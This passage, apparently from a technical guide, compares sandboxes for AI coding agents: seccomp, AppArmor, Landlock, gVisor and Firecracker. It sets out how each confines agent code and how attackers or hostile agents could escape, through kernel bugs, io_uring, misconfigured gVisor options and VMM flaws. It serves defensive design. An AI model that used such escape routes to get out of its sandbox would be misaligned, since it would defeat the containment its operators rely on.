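Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, applies no seccomp profile unless configured to, so a sandbox image tested under Docker may run without a filter in a cluster. A pod (a group of containers) can request the runtime's default profile by setting `RuntimeDefault`, or an administrator can make that profile the default for a whole machine by starting its Kubernetes agent with `--seccomp-default`. Privileged containers run without a filter in either case. A custom profile must be a file on the machine, and the examples in Kubernetes' *Restrict a Container's Syscalls with seccomp* are in `/var/lib/kubelet/seccomp/profiles`.

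### Checks deeper in the kernel

Linux security modules check operations inside the kernel, after the system call has begun. AppArmor gives a program or container a profile that lists permitted files by path. SELinux labels processes and files and applies rules to the labels. Where AppArmor is available, Docker automatically generates and loads a default profile for containers.

Docker's response to a kernel vulnerability in 2026 shows why a host may need one of these modules as well as seccomp. CVE-2026-31431 affected AF_ALG, a type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's cryptography. Any process that could create such a socket could alter cached file contents shared with the host and other containers. Kernels going back to 2017 had the bug, default Docker containers could create the sockets, and several Linux distributions had no fix ready when the details became public. *Mitigating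 CVE-2026-31431 ("Copy Fail") in Docker Engine* (Docker, 2026) describes what followed.

Docker's first update blocked `socket` calls that requested AF_ALG. An older call, `socketcall`, can also create sockets, but it passes its arguments by pointer, which seccomp filters can't follow, so the update blocked that call completely. This broke networking in many 32-bit programs, including all Go programs compiled for 32-bit x86. Five days later, Docker allowed `socketcall` again and moved the AF_ALG block to AppArmor and SELinux, which check when the kernel creates the socket, whichever system call requested it.

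Cormack, in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, withdrew an earlier set of Docker restrictions because `socketcall` made them ineffective, and advised users who wanted the restrictions to block all 32-bit calls. That advice suits most agent sandboxes, since few coding tasks need 32-bit programs. In November 2026, Docker Engine 29.10.0 blocked obsolete socket types again, in both the AppArmor and seccomp profiles, according to Docker's *release notes*. A host with neither AppArmor nor SELinux still gets only the seccomp part. On SELinux systems, the AF_ALG block also depends on a Docker option that is off by default.

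An administrator normally configures AppArmor and SELinux, but any process can use Landlock to restrict itself and its children without root. The launcher lists the directories that the agent's command can read or write, and the kernel applies the rules when it resolves a path, so the race that defeats seccomp doesn't arise. According to Wang and Zheng, Landlock gained file rules in version 1, TCP port rules in version 4, and limits on signals and some local sockets in version 6, which requires Linux 6.12. None of these versions covers UDP, which name lookup normally uses.

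Landlock and seccomp solve different problems. Landlock can protect an SSH key while leaving the project directory open, but the kernel has already run some of its path-handling code by the time it refuses a file request. Landlock therefore does much more to protect files than to shrink the attack surface.

### The dispute over user namespaces

Many sandbox tools need user namespaces to set up mounts and networks without root on the host. Rootless Docker, bubblewrap and Chromium's browser sandbox all use them. If a host forbids ordinary users from creating user namespaces, the usual alternative is a helper program that runs as root, and a bug in the helper can give an attacker root on the host.

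The objection to user namespaces is that a process with full capabilities in its own namespace can reach more kernel code, such as packet filtering. Much of this code was written when only root could reach it, so its developers could assume the caller was trusted.

Linux distributions handle unprivileged user namespaces differently. Debian long shipped a kernel setting that turned them off, then enabled them by default in Debian 11. Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has used AppArmor to deny capabilities in new user namespaces to programs without a suitable profile. This keeps browsers working but requires maintaining a list of trusted programs.

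For an agent host, the two sides conflict less than they seem to, because the launcher can create one user namespace and then install a filter that stops the agent's code from creating another. Docker's default profile already blocks new namespaces inside a container. Setting `seccomp=unconfined` turns that profile off, and the example in Docker's documentation then creates a user namespace and becomes root inside it. The approach fails when the agent has to run a browser or another sandbox that needs its own namespace. Such an agent is a good candidate for a microVM.

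### io_uring

io_uring is a Linux interface for fast input and output. A program writes requests into memory that it shares with the kernel, and the kernel carries them out, often many at a time. Its requests can open files, make connections and send messages.

A seccomp filter can block io_uring altogether, but it can't permit some io_uring requests and refuse others, because it checks the system calls that set up and run io_uring but not the requests in shared memory. A profile that forbids `connect` but permits io_uring can therefore still let a program make connections. Edge reports that the kernel developer Jann Horn raised this problem in 2020.

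The strongest evidence for blocking io_uring came from Google, which pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel. In June 2023, Google reported on its security blog that about 60% of 42 submissions to this programme exploited io_uring, and that it had paid roughly $1 million for those io_uring submissions. Every submission that got past Google's additional defences used io_uring.

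One optional interface, io_uring, accounted for most of the successful attacks, and most software can do without it. Its share of the kernel's exploitable bugs may have been smaller than 60%, because researchers paid per exploit have a reason to concentrate on new code where others have already succeeded. Developers have also had three years since then to fix bugs.

Google disabled io_uring on ChromeOS and its production servers, and used a seccomp filter to keep Android apps from reaching it. Docker also stopped allowing io_uring in its default seccomp profile. *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, a user's report from 2024, describes programs failing with "operation not permitted" under Docker 25. Docker's documentation still lists all three io_uring calls as blocked, because of vulnerabilities that could let code break out of containers. Since Linux 6.6, an administrator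 can also use `kernel.io_uring_disabled` to disable the interface for the whole machine, including processes that have no seccomp filter.

An agent host with a shared kernel should block io_uring unless a workload needs it. Databases and language runtimes that use it for speed can usually switch to ordinary system calls.

### Sandlock, a design for agents

Sandlock combines these controls into a sandbox for developers' own machines, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. It needs neither root nor a container image. Wang and Zheng divide its rules into two groups:

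- *Static rules* are known before the command starts, such as which directories it can write to. Landlock and a seccomp filter enforce these in the kernel.
- *Runtime decisions* depend on what the command does, such as which server it contacts. User notification sends these calls to a supervisor.

When an agent runs `npm install` and then the project's tests, a callback in the supervisor can detect when the test runner starts and cut off network access from then on. Hostile code can rename a program, so Wang and Zheng treat the command's name only as a signal and rely on removing network access for protection.

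The supervisor avoids the race over pointers by copying a network address, checking it, and making the connection from its own copy. When a callback has to examine a command's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every process that could change them, and blocks the command if it can't. Sandlock can also hold back file changes until the user accepts or discards them, and run two linked commands with different permissions, so that one reads private data and only the other has network access.

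Wang and Zheng measured the costs on a laptop-class processor:

| Operation | Without a sandbox | Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a trivial command | about 1 ms | about 6 ms |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |
| Small network exchange through the supervisor | 20 µs | 55 µs |

Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to start the same command. The extra 35 microseconds per network exchange hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer, but it could matter to a test suite that sends many small messages. The kernel can enforce a policy that depends only on TCP ports, which avoids the delay. `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary directories, but nobody has tested a wide range of agents' tools.

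The security evidence is thinner than the performance evidence. Sandlock passed ten checks of whether its rules worked, such as refusing a read outside the permitted directories, but none was an attempt to break the sandbox. Its seccomp filter blocks a list of system calls and allows the rest, so the agent's code can still reach much of the host kernel. The man-pages recommend the opposite approach, which is to allow only listed calls. Sandlock's memory limit counts the address space requested through certain calls, and Wang and Zheng acknowledge that cgroups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust memory.

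Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model and recommend a microVM for hostile workloads from many tenants. Sandlock is a reasonable choice for a developer whose agent makes mistakes or follows malicious instructions to steal files, but it offers little protection against an agent that can exploit the kernel.

### Signs that the restrictions have failed

Some failures are obvious because a tool stops working:

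| Sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Programs can't start threads | The filter refuses `clone3` with the wrong error | Return error 38 |
| 32-bit programs lose networking | The filter blocks `socketcall` | Use AppArmor or SELinux to restrict socket types |
| A database or runtime can't start io_uring | The default profile blocks it | Switch the program to ordinary input and output |
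| A test runner can't stop a hung test | Docker's AppArmor profile blocks signals on some recent Ubuntu hosts | Upgrade to Docker Engine 29.10.1 |

Some system calls appear only in rarely used parts of a program, as the man-pages warn, so a seccomp profile can pass its tests and fail weeks later.

A missing restriction is hard to notice because every tool keeps working. Before Docker Engine 29.4.3, restarting Docker after an upgrade didn't load the new AppArmor profile, and the host kept the old one until it rebooted. A sandbox that uses Landlock may drop its network rules on an older kernel without warning. Sandlock avoids this by not starting if the kernel lacks a feature it needs. In June 2026, Docker also fixed a flaw that let a crafted build request turn off seccomp and AppArmor for the build container.

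Seccomp probably fails silently most often because someone turns the profile off to make a build pass. When the `socketcall` change broke 32-bit programs, Docker warned users not to set `seccomp=unconfined`. It offered a profile that restored only the blocked call and advised using it only for containers that needed it, since code in those containers could still exploit the bug on an unpatched kernel. Exceptions should be as narrow as possible and have an expiry date.

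The `Seccomp` line in `/proc/<pid>/status` reads 2 if a process has a filter and 0 if it has none. It doesn't show what the filter blocks, so a start-up test inside the sandbox should also attempt a few forbidden operations, such as creating a user namespace and starting io_uring. If any of them succeeds, the test should prevent the agent from running.

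## Answering system calls in a userspace kernel: gVisor

A coding agent restricted by a seccomp filter can still reach much of the host kernel. gVisor, which Google released in 2018, reduces this access by answering the agent's system calls in an ordinary host process.

### The parts and their work

gVisor's central component is the Sentry, a userspace kernel written in Go. Each sandbox gets its own Sentry, which has its own process table, memory management, filesystems, signals and namespaces. A component called the platform catches the agent's system calls and passes them to the Sentry. Netstack, part of the Sentry, handles TCP/IP networking. A helper process called the Gofer sets up the sandbox's files and runs outside the sandbox with slightly more privilege.

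A program called `runsc` starts the gVisor sandbox. It accepts the same commands as runc, so Docker and Kubernetes can launch a sandbox much as they launch an ordinary container.

A builder can choose between two platforms:

- *Systrap*, the default, uses seccomp to catch calls instead of judging them. As gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) explains, any system call by the agent's code triggers a signal. A handler that gVisor installed in the process then writes the details into memory shared with the Sentry, and the Sentry carries out the call.
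- *KVM* uses the processor's virtualization features to catch calls and keep address spaces apart. The Sentry acts as the guest kernel, but there are no emulated devices.

gVisor's *Changing Platforms* recommends the KVM platform for physical machines only, because Systrap is often faster inside a virtual machine. The two also differ in security, since each depends on different host kernel code.

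### One file read and one network send

Suppose the install script opens a configuration file that came with its container image. Under the default settings, five things happen:

1. The script calls `openat`, and the platform hands the call to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own directory tree. It generates some files itself, such as those under `/proc`, and needs no host file for them.
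3. For a file stored on the host, the Sentry makes its own `openat` call, starting from a descriptor that the Gofer supplied for the container's files.
4. The host kernel opens the file and returns a descriptor to the Sentry. The script receives a separate number that is valid only inside the sandbox.
5. When the script reads the file, the Sentry makes a host read call and passes the data on.

The Gofer used to perform the third step, and many descriptions of gVisor predate the change. *Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) describes the new design, which became the default that year. The Sentry's seccomp filter now permits `openat`, but only with an option that stops the host kernel from following a symbolic link. The Sentry also needs more privileges, including a capability that overrides file permissions. Ranjan acknowledges that gVisor now relies less on its filter and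 more on Linux's filesystem isolation.

A builder who prefers the older, stricter arrangement can turn directfs off in Docker's configuration:

```json
{
  "runtimes": {
    "runsc": {
      "path": "/usr/local/bin/runsc",
      "runtimeArgs": ["--directfs=false"]
    }
  }
}
```

The Gofer then performs every file operation, which is slower. gVisor's *Filesystem* describes another option, supplying the container image in EROFS, a read-only format. The Sentry maps the whole image into its memory and reads files from there without host file calls. This suits an agent's base image because gVisor already keeps changes to the root filesystem in a separate layer by default.

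Next, the script sends a request to a package registry. Netstack creates the connection and divides the data into packets, which the Sentry writes to a virtual Ethernet device. The host kernel forwards the packets and can apply egress rules, as it would for any container.

The Sentry's filter stops it from creating or connecting host sockets, so the script cannot choose a socket type in the host kernel. Code in a gVisor sandbox therefore should not have been able to reach the AF_ALG vulnerability that Docker had to block in 2026. An optional host networking mode uses the host's network code directly for speed, but gVisor (2019) warns that this exposes the host to attack.

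### How many calls remain

gVisor's current table for Arm processors covers 294 Linux calls, of which the Sentry implements 250 fully or partly. An older gVisor table for x86 processors gives 274 of 350. The Arm percentage is higher (85% against 78%), but x86 Linux has more obsolete calls that nobody needs to implement, so the difference doesn't measure progress. The 44 missing Arm calls include ones for loading kernel modules, restarting the machine and running eBPF programs, which few coding tasks need. "Partly" can mean very little. The calls that lock a program's memory so that it never reaches the disk, for example, are only stubs.

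The Sentry's own calls to the host matter more for security. In 2019, it needed 53 system calls, or 68 with networking. Directfs has since added file operations, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 84 calls in the filter they examined in 2026. The number varies between installations because gVisor builds the filter at startup from the chosen platform and options such as host networking and GPU support (Perot, 2024, *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*). The rules for a particular version are defined in *package config* in gVisor's source code.

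*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* measured how much host code runs behind such calls, for both gVisor and Firecracker.

### What an attacker has to defeat

An exploit chain against gVisor must usually start with a bug in the Sentry, which the attacker can trigger through a system call or a page fault (an access to memory that the kernel hasn't yet mapped). Exploiting that bug gives the attacker everything in the sandbox and control of the Sentry's process. That process runs as an unprivileged user in its own namespaces, with none of the host's directories visible. If it makes a system call that isn't on its allowed list, the host kernel kills the sandbox, so an attacker who explores carelessly is likely to end the attack.

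The second bug must be in host code that the remaining calls can reach, which is normally the host kernel but could also be the Gofer.

Go's memory safety makes the first bug harder to find. Go checks array bounds and manages memory automatically, which prevents most buffer overflows and uses of freed memory, two common ways to take over a kernel written in C. Code can still corrupt memory if it uses Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses the checks, or if several threads access the same data at once. gVisor's developers allow `unsafe` only in files whose names end in "unsafe.go", so that reviewers can find it. They also test the Sentry continuously with random inputs.

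Memory safety doesn't prevent logic errors, such as checking permissions against the wrong user, and developers reimplementing Linux have many chances to make them. Tencent's engineers found that the Sentry changed the wrong field when a program used `poll` to wait for input. That was a compatibility fault rather than a reported vulnerability, but a similar mistake in a permission check could be serious.

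Some attacks need only a bug in the host kernel. The agent's code runs directly on the processor, and the host kernel still handles interrupts and hardware exceptions. With Systrap, the host kernel also delivers a signal for each intercepted call. gVisor's developers cite POPSS, a flaw that attackers could exploit without any particular system call and that also affected the Xen hypervisor. gVisor relies on the host to protect against this kind of flaw.

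Supporting GPUs exposes more of the host. The developers' general rule is to pass no system call through to the host, but gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises GPU support that relays driver operations to the host's drivers. The agent's code can then trigger bugs in those drivers, as it could in an ordinary container, and the Sentry may do little to stop it.

### Advisories and easy mistakes

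gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* ranks escapes that run arbitrary code on the host as the most severe type of flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a sandbox problem to gVisor's developers. They said that they released a fix the following week, and that exploiting the problem required a non-standard configuration that their documentation discourages. A builder should therefore review a host's gVisor options as well as its version.

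The quick test command `runsc do` is also risky, because it gives the sandbox read access to the host's entire filesystem by default. An agent started this way could read the developer's SSH key without any exploit. gVisor's developers intend the command only for trying out the software and recommend testing gVisor's security through Docker.

A misconfigured launcher might also start an ordinary container instead of a gVisor sandbox. Running `dmesg`, which prints kernel messages, is an easy way to check. Inside gVisor, it prints "Starting gVisor..." followed by jokes such as "Searching for needles in stacks".

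### What it costs

gVisor adds little overhead to computation. According to its *Performance Guide*, reading and writing memory is as fast as usual once the memory is mapped. Page faults go through the Sentry, so a program that keeps requesting new memory slows down. The guide's charts are less useful for a new host because they show an older platform that intercepted system calls much more slowly.

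Most of gVisor's overhead comes from system calls. gVisor (2021) published measurements by the payments company Ant, which timed `getpid`, a call that does almost no work, on an older Intel server using gVisor's KVM platform. The call took 830 nanoseconds in gVisor, compared with 62 on plain Linux and 236 on Linux with a common protection against processor flaws turned on. The slowdown was therefore 13-fold or under fourfold, depending on the baseline. Neither figure predicts how much a whole program slows down, because programs spend much of their time doing other things.

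**Software builds** combine computation with many file operations. Perot timed a build of Abseil, a C++ library, without a sandbox, under gVisor, and under gVisor with a seccomp filter that approved everything. The real filter added up to 3.4 seconds, about 3.6% of the total time and 15% of gVisor's overhead. These figures imply that the build took roughly 94 seconds under gVisor and 72 without it, a slowdown of about 30%. Perot ran this test before Perot and colleagues improved the filter, and notes that the overhead varies greatly between platforms.

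Directfs made file access faster. In Ranjan's tests, which used Systrap and host directories mounted into the sandbox, it cut the time to run realistic workloads by 12% and to load Ruby by 17%. Repeated `stat` calls, which look up a file's details, became more than twice as fast. These tests compare gVisor with and without directfs, so they don't show how much slower gVisor still is than an ordinary container.

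**Networking** has the weakest evidence. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a security design for nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company, and reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a TCP connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads. Maiti considers the connection delay negligible because the agents wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response. That seems right for calls to a model. Even a package installation that opened 200 connections one after another would take at most a second longer.

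The figures are less certain. Maiti gives no test design, and although the paper reports a 90-day deployment, its history of the fleet lists gVisor under the "current migration target" rather than any of the three versions already in use. The figures are best read as rough estimates until somebody publishes a repeatable test.

### What a coding agent will find missing

The largest published compatibility test comes from Tencent, which runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train coding agents by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for completing tasks. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 test cases from ten collections under both runc and gVisor:

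| Collection | Cases | Passed under runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100% | 94.38% | 97.75% |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% |
| All ten | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that replacing runc with gVisor causes almost no loss of correctness. That is a fair reading of the total, but gVisor's tiny lead in the total probably reflects unreliable tests and hides some remaining failures. All 89 terminal-bench2 cases passed under runc, while two still failed under gVisor. In Multi-SWE-RL, about 65 fewer cases passed under gVisor than under runc. Most of the original failures came from a few projects, so one fix could repair hundreds of cases. A host running an older gVisor release may still have these problems.

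About 13% of cases failed even under runc, so a builder should run the same tests there before attributing failures to gVisor. Some failures seen only under gVisor came from race conditions in the builds themselves, which slower system calls exposed by changing the timing of build tools such as Gradle and CMake.

Tests can also pass despite a problem. Because of the `poll` error, the terminal program tmux used 96.6% of a processor core in each agent's sandbox, compared with almost nothing under runc. Tan and colleagues noticed the problem because the cluster's processors were unusually busy.

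gVisor's *Applications* and the call tables show which kinds of work are likely to cause trouble:

| Agent's task | What happens in gVisor |
|---|---|
| Use software built on io_uring | It is off by default, but most language runtimes switch to ordinary calls |
| Rerun tests when a file changes | The watcher sees only changes made inside the sandbox, so it can miss a developer's edits from the host |
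| Profile a program | The kernel's performance counters are unavailable |
| Debug a program | `ptrace` works, apart from two options |
| Run Docker | gVisor supports only part of the packet-filtering interface, though its developers aim to cover what Docker needs |
| Mount a disk image | The host must mount it and share the files |
| Run a virtual machine or phone emulator with KVM | Unsupported |
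| Limit one greedy process | Memory and processor limits apply to the whole sandbox, not to processes within it |

The last gap matters when an agent starts a runaway test. Host limits protect other sandboxes, but the test can still use up all the resources available to the agent's own shell.

gVisor may suit browsers better than a filtered container does. The Sentry implements seccomp and user namespaces itself, so a browser can in principle build its own sandbox without reaching the host's user-namespace code. Anyone relying on this should try the particular browser first.

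### Why agent platforms choose it

Tan and colleagues chose gVisor partly because it runs inside ordinary virtual machines, which are cheaper to rent than physical servers. Tencent also wanted to keep its existing Docker and Kubernetes systems and avoid maintaining a guest kernel. The team's claim that microVMs must run on bare metal is too strong, because some cloud providers support nested virtualization, though it can be slow. gVisor's *Platform Portability* (2020) says more carefully that hardware virtualization needs expensive machines to run safely with good performance.

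Another reason is that a gVisor sandbox takes memory from the host as it needs it and returns it afterwards, while a virtual machine usually reserves memory in advance. This suits agents, which often sit idle while waiting for a model's output and then start a large build. gVisor's developers advertise "orders of magnitude" more sandboxes per machine, but they give no measurement with that claim. The Sentry also leaves many operations to the host instead of keeping its own copies of data, which saves memory but can make those operations slower.

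Google's Cloud Run and DigitalOcean's App Platform use gVisor for customers' code, and OpenAI and Anthropic use it to run untrusted or AI-generated code. Kubernetes users can select gVisor with one line, `runtimeClassName: gvisor`. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) uses this line in an example for Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that manages isolated sessions for agents. The example also drops all capabilities and withholds the cluster's access token, because gVisor doesn't protect credentials inside the sandbox.

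The main objection to gVisor is that every sandbox on a machine still depends on one host kernel. That kernel enforces the Sentry's filter, namespaces and resource limits, so an attacker who exploits it can defeat them all. Packing more sandboxes onto a machine makes this worse, since a single escape may expose more tenants. MicroVMs also depend on the host kernel, but they use different parts of it.

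Running gVisor inside a virtual machine partly answers the objection. An attacker who gets past the Sentry and the kernel beneath it controls that virtual machine and all the sandboxes in it, but still has to escape the virtual machine to reach the physical host. If each virtual machine serves only one tenant, the attacker also has to escape it to reach other tenants.

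## Giving each agent its own virtual machine: Firecracker and Kata Containers

Some agents' tools need features that gVisor doesn't provide. A microVM gives each agent a real Linux kernel, so debuggers and container daemons usually work, and the agent can be root without sharing a kernel with other tenants. The host still has to supply processor time, a disk and a network, and a hostile agent can attack the host code that supplies them.

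*Tide* (2026), a paper on agents' memory use, calls microVMs the sandbox of choice on agent platforms such as E2B and Amazon's AgentCore. On these platforms, the harness runs in the same microVM as the commands it starts. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel therefore also controls the harness and any credentials it holds, without escaping the microVM.

The "micro" in "microVM" refers to the VMM, which emulates few devices. The guest can be as large as any other. According to Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a microVM has the same hardware boundary as an ordinary virtual machine.

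### How Firecracker starts a guest

Firecracker is a VMM that AWS released as open source in 2018. AWS uses it for Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of customers' code more than 15 trillion times a month, according to Firecracker's website. Each Firecracker process runs one microVM. According to a guide by Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents, the process has an API thread that takes instructions from the host, a VMM thread that emulates the devices, and one thread for each virtual processor.

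Starting a guest takes five steps:

1. The launcher runs the jailer, a companion program that builds a restricted environment and starts Firecracker inside it.
2. Firecracker opens a Unix socket, a local connection point that appears as a file, and its API thread waits for instructions there.
3. The launcher sends four short requests. They name the guest kernel's file and boot options, the disk image, and the host network device to use, and then tell Firecracker to start.
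4. Firecracker asks KVM to create the virtual machine and copies the guest kernel straight into its memory. An ordinary virtual machine would first run a BIOS, the start-up software of a PC.
5. The VMM thread and the virtual processor threads install their seccomp filters. Each processor thread then asks KVM to run guest code until something needs the host's attention.

Anyone who can write to the API socket can choose which host files the guest receives as disks, so only the launcher should have access to the socket.

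### One disk read and one packet

To read from the virtual disk, the guest's driver queues a request and then writes to a notification address. That write makes the processor leave the guest, and KVM alerts Firecracker. The VMM thread checks that the request's buffers lie within the guest's memory and makes an ordinary `pread` call on the disk image. Firecracker puts the data in the guest's buffers, and KVM sends the guest an interrupt to signal that the data is ready.

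A network request also goes through the guest kernel first. When the install script opens a connection, the guest kernel's TCP/IP code turns the data into packets and queues them. Firecracker writes each packet to a TAP device, a virtual network card in the host kernel. The host kernel then routes and filters the packet as if it had come from a physical machine.

The type of socket the script opens is not visible to the host. A script that used AF_ALG, the socket type that Docker had to block, would reach only the guest kernel's copy of the flawed code. But all of the guest's traffic still passes through host kernel code, as *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) points out in its analysis of Firecracker's attack surface.

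### What Firecracker leaves out

Firecracker doesn't emulate graphics cards, USB ports, sound cards or old disk controllers. Sources count the remaining devices differently. Browserbase lists four: a network card, a disk, a serial console and vsock (a direct channel between guest and host). Firecracker's website gives five. Northflank, a company that sells sandboxes, lists six, adding a minimal keyboard controller and a memory balloon, which lets the host take back memory from the guest.

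Some of Firecracker's omissions affect coding agents. It can't share a host directory with the guest, so a developer has to copy the project in or put it on a disk image. It also can't pass a GPU to the guest. E2B's *Account, billing & limits* confirms that its sandboxes are CPU-only, even in a customer's own cloud account, and recommends CPU-only builds of machine-learning libraries. Northflank says Vercel Sandbox and Fly.io's Sprites have the same limit.

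Optional features bring back some of the omitted code. Firecracker's virtual devices normally connect through MMIO, a simple method, but since version 1.13.0 a host can choose PCI, the standard used by PCs, for faster input and output. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in this PCI code that let root in the guest crash the VMM and, under further conditions such as a custom guest kernel, might have let it run code on the host. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed the flaw, and hosts that kept the default MMIO were not affected. An agent that installs system packages often has root in its guest, so it would often meet the root requirement. The flaw was an out-of-bounds write, a type of bug that Firecracker's implementation language, Rust, is meant to make rare.

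*Putting a Padlock on Lambda* added a virtual TPM, a device that stores keys and records which software has started, to Firecracker. This lengthened Firecracker by only 1,257 lines, or about 2%. But the device passes the guest's data to a separate host program, and exploiting a bug in that program could amount to an escape. A line count of the VMM alone would not reflect the risk from that program.

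### Confining the VMM

The VMM is the host process that an escaping agent is most likely to take over first. Firecracker limits the damage with seccomp filters and the jailer.

Each kind of Firecracker thread has its own seccomp filter, which checks system call arguments as well as call numbers. A virtual processor thread can make the `ioctl` call that runs the guest, but it can't create a socket. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a filter on all five threads of E2B's Firecracker process. Debug builds have no default filters, according to Firecracker's seccomp documentation, so anyone who compiles Firecracker should check the `Seccomp` line for every thread under `/proc/<pid>/task/`.

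The separation between threads is weaker than it looks because they share one memory space, so code that controls one thread can interfere with the others. A builder should assume that an attacker in the VMM can make any system call that any of its filters permits.

The jailer gives Firecracker its own root directory, a separate process list, cgroup limits and an unprivileged user ID. Firecracker's *Production Host Setup Recommendations* advises using a different user ID for each microVM, so that an attacker who breaks out of one jail can't open another's files. Firecracker doesn't come with any cgroup limits, so the builder has to choose them.

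An attacker who takes over a well-confined VMM can change that guest's disk image and send packets through its TAP device. To reach another tenant or the rest of the host, the attacker needs a second bug, usually in the host kernel. An attacker who has taken over gVisor's Sentry is in much the same position.

The jailer also has to be correct, because it starts as root to get the privileges it needs to set up the jail. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports a flaw in the jailer that could let a user overwrite any file on the host. According to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the user needed an account on the host and write access to the jail's directories, and the jailer had to run as root. Code inside a guest has no host account, so the flaw alone didn't let agents escape. It mattered most on hosts where other users or services could write to those directories.

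AWS fixed the flaw in versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1, and advised anyone who couldn't upgrade to restrict the jail directory to a trusted user. The jailer adds little to the attack surface but belongs to the trusted computing base.

A host can have one of these two fixes without the other. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the self-hosted version of E2B defaulted to Firecracker 1.14.1, which includes the jailer fix but predates the PCI fix. The missing PCI fix would matter only if the host had PCI turned on.

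### What the guest still reaches

| Host code | How the guest makes it run |
|---|---|
| KVM | It changes processor settings, touches memory the host hasn't supplied yet, or uses the interrupt controller and timer that KVM emulates |
| The VMM's device code | It fills queues and writes to device registers |
| Host networking | It sends packets, which the host filters and forwards |
| Host storage | It reads and writes blocks, which the host finds in a disk image |
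| Host logging | It writes to the serial console or causes errors that Firecracker records |

Firecracker doesn't limit how much a guest can write to the serial console, so a guest could fill the host's disk or memory. *Production Host Setup Recommendations* advises turning the console off in production, but guest code can turn it on again, so the host should also send the output to a fixed-size buffer or discard it.

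KVM matters most because it runs in ring 0 on the host and every guest depends on it. According to the threat model for Kata Containers, a project that runs containers in virtual machines, a vulnerability in the host kernel could let one guest bring down the others or affect the whole system.

*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020) gives reason to doubt that a microVM leaves little host code exposed. Anjali and colleagues ran the same small benchmarks in Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker, and recorded which host kernel code was executed. Firecracker and gVisor both executed substantially more of it than ordinary Linux processes did. gVisor and the containers executed largely the same code, though at different frequencies.

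A packet's path helps explain this. When the guest sends a packet, the guest's network code runs inside the microVM, but the host kernel still has to run KVM, the TAP driver and its own routing code.

The result doesn't mean that Firecracker has a larger attack surface than a container, because the benchmarks recorded the code that ordinary programs caused to run, while an attacker looks for code that unusual requests can reach. A hostile program in a container can try hundreds of system calls and options that a benchmark never uses. In a microVM, the same program has to go through KVM or a few devices, and Firecracker sets most of the arguments to the host's system calls. The gVisor results are out of date, since gVisor has replaced its default way of intercepting system calls and its way of accessing files since 2020.

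Andronchik and Lokhmakov's newer measurements support the same conclusion. Firecracker made the same 13 distinct host system calls whether the script printed a word or loaded pandas and NumPy, and loading the libraries raised the total number of calls by only 6%. Under runc, the total rose about fifteenfold. The guest kernel evidently handled most of the extra work. But 13 system calls can run a lot of host code, and a trace of system calls doesn't show what KVM does inside the host kernel. I expect a repeat of the 2020 study would again find that Firecracker runs plenty of host code, but that the agent directly controls little of it.

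### Start-up time and memory

Agache and colleagues reported Firecracker's speed and memory use in 2020, and the project's website gives current figures:

| | 2020 paper | Current website |
|---|---|---|
| Time to boot | About 100 ms, or 150 ms including the API requests | Under 125 ms |
| Memory overhead per microVM | About 3 MB | Under 5 MiB |

The website also says that one host can create up to 150 microVMs a second. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) already listed all three of the website's figures, so they are long-standing targets rather than evidence of how a 2026 server performs. They also assume the small guest kernel configuration Firecracker recommends. The boot time ends when the guest starts its first program, and an agent may then wait much longer for its language runtime and tools.

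The memory figure covers only the VMM's own use. The guest's kernel, programs and cached files need additional memory, usually hundreds of times more for a coding agent. In 2020 the VMM's overhead was 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU, so the choice of VMM mattered most for very small guests.

When they need a fast start, most services restore guests from a snapshot instead of booting each one. To make the snapshot, they boot one guest, load its software, and save its memory and device state. Browserbase reports that Lambda's use of snapshots cut the start time of Java programs from more than eight seconds to under one. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on storing snapshots, explains why microVMs depend on them. Linux can copy a running process with little overhead by sharing its memory, but every microVM needs its own KVM objects, virtual processors and devices.

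A guest restored from a snapshot runs the kernel saved in that snapshot, so installing a patched guest kernel doesn't protect restored guests until someone makes a new snapshot with it. Guests restored from the same snapshot also start with identical memory, including any secrets and the state of random number generators, unless software in the guest refreshes them.

### Kata Containers, from pod request to process

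Firecracker starts virtual machines and leaves everything else to the builder. Kata Containers connects virtual machines to Kubernetes, so that a pod can run in its own guest while users keep their ordinary container images. A user selects it with `runtimeClassName`, the same field that selects gVisor. The pod then starts in six steps:

1. Kubernetes asks containerd, the program that manages containers on the machine, for a new pod. containerd starts Kata's *shim*, a host process that stands in for the pod's containers.
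2. The shim reads Kata's configuration and starts the chosen VMM with a guest kernel and a small system image. Kata supports QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor, Firecracker and Dragonball.
3. Inside the guest, Kata's *guest agent* starts and waits for instructions, normally over vsock. It is an ordinary management program and has nothing to do with the AI agent.
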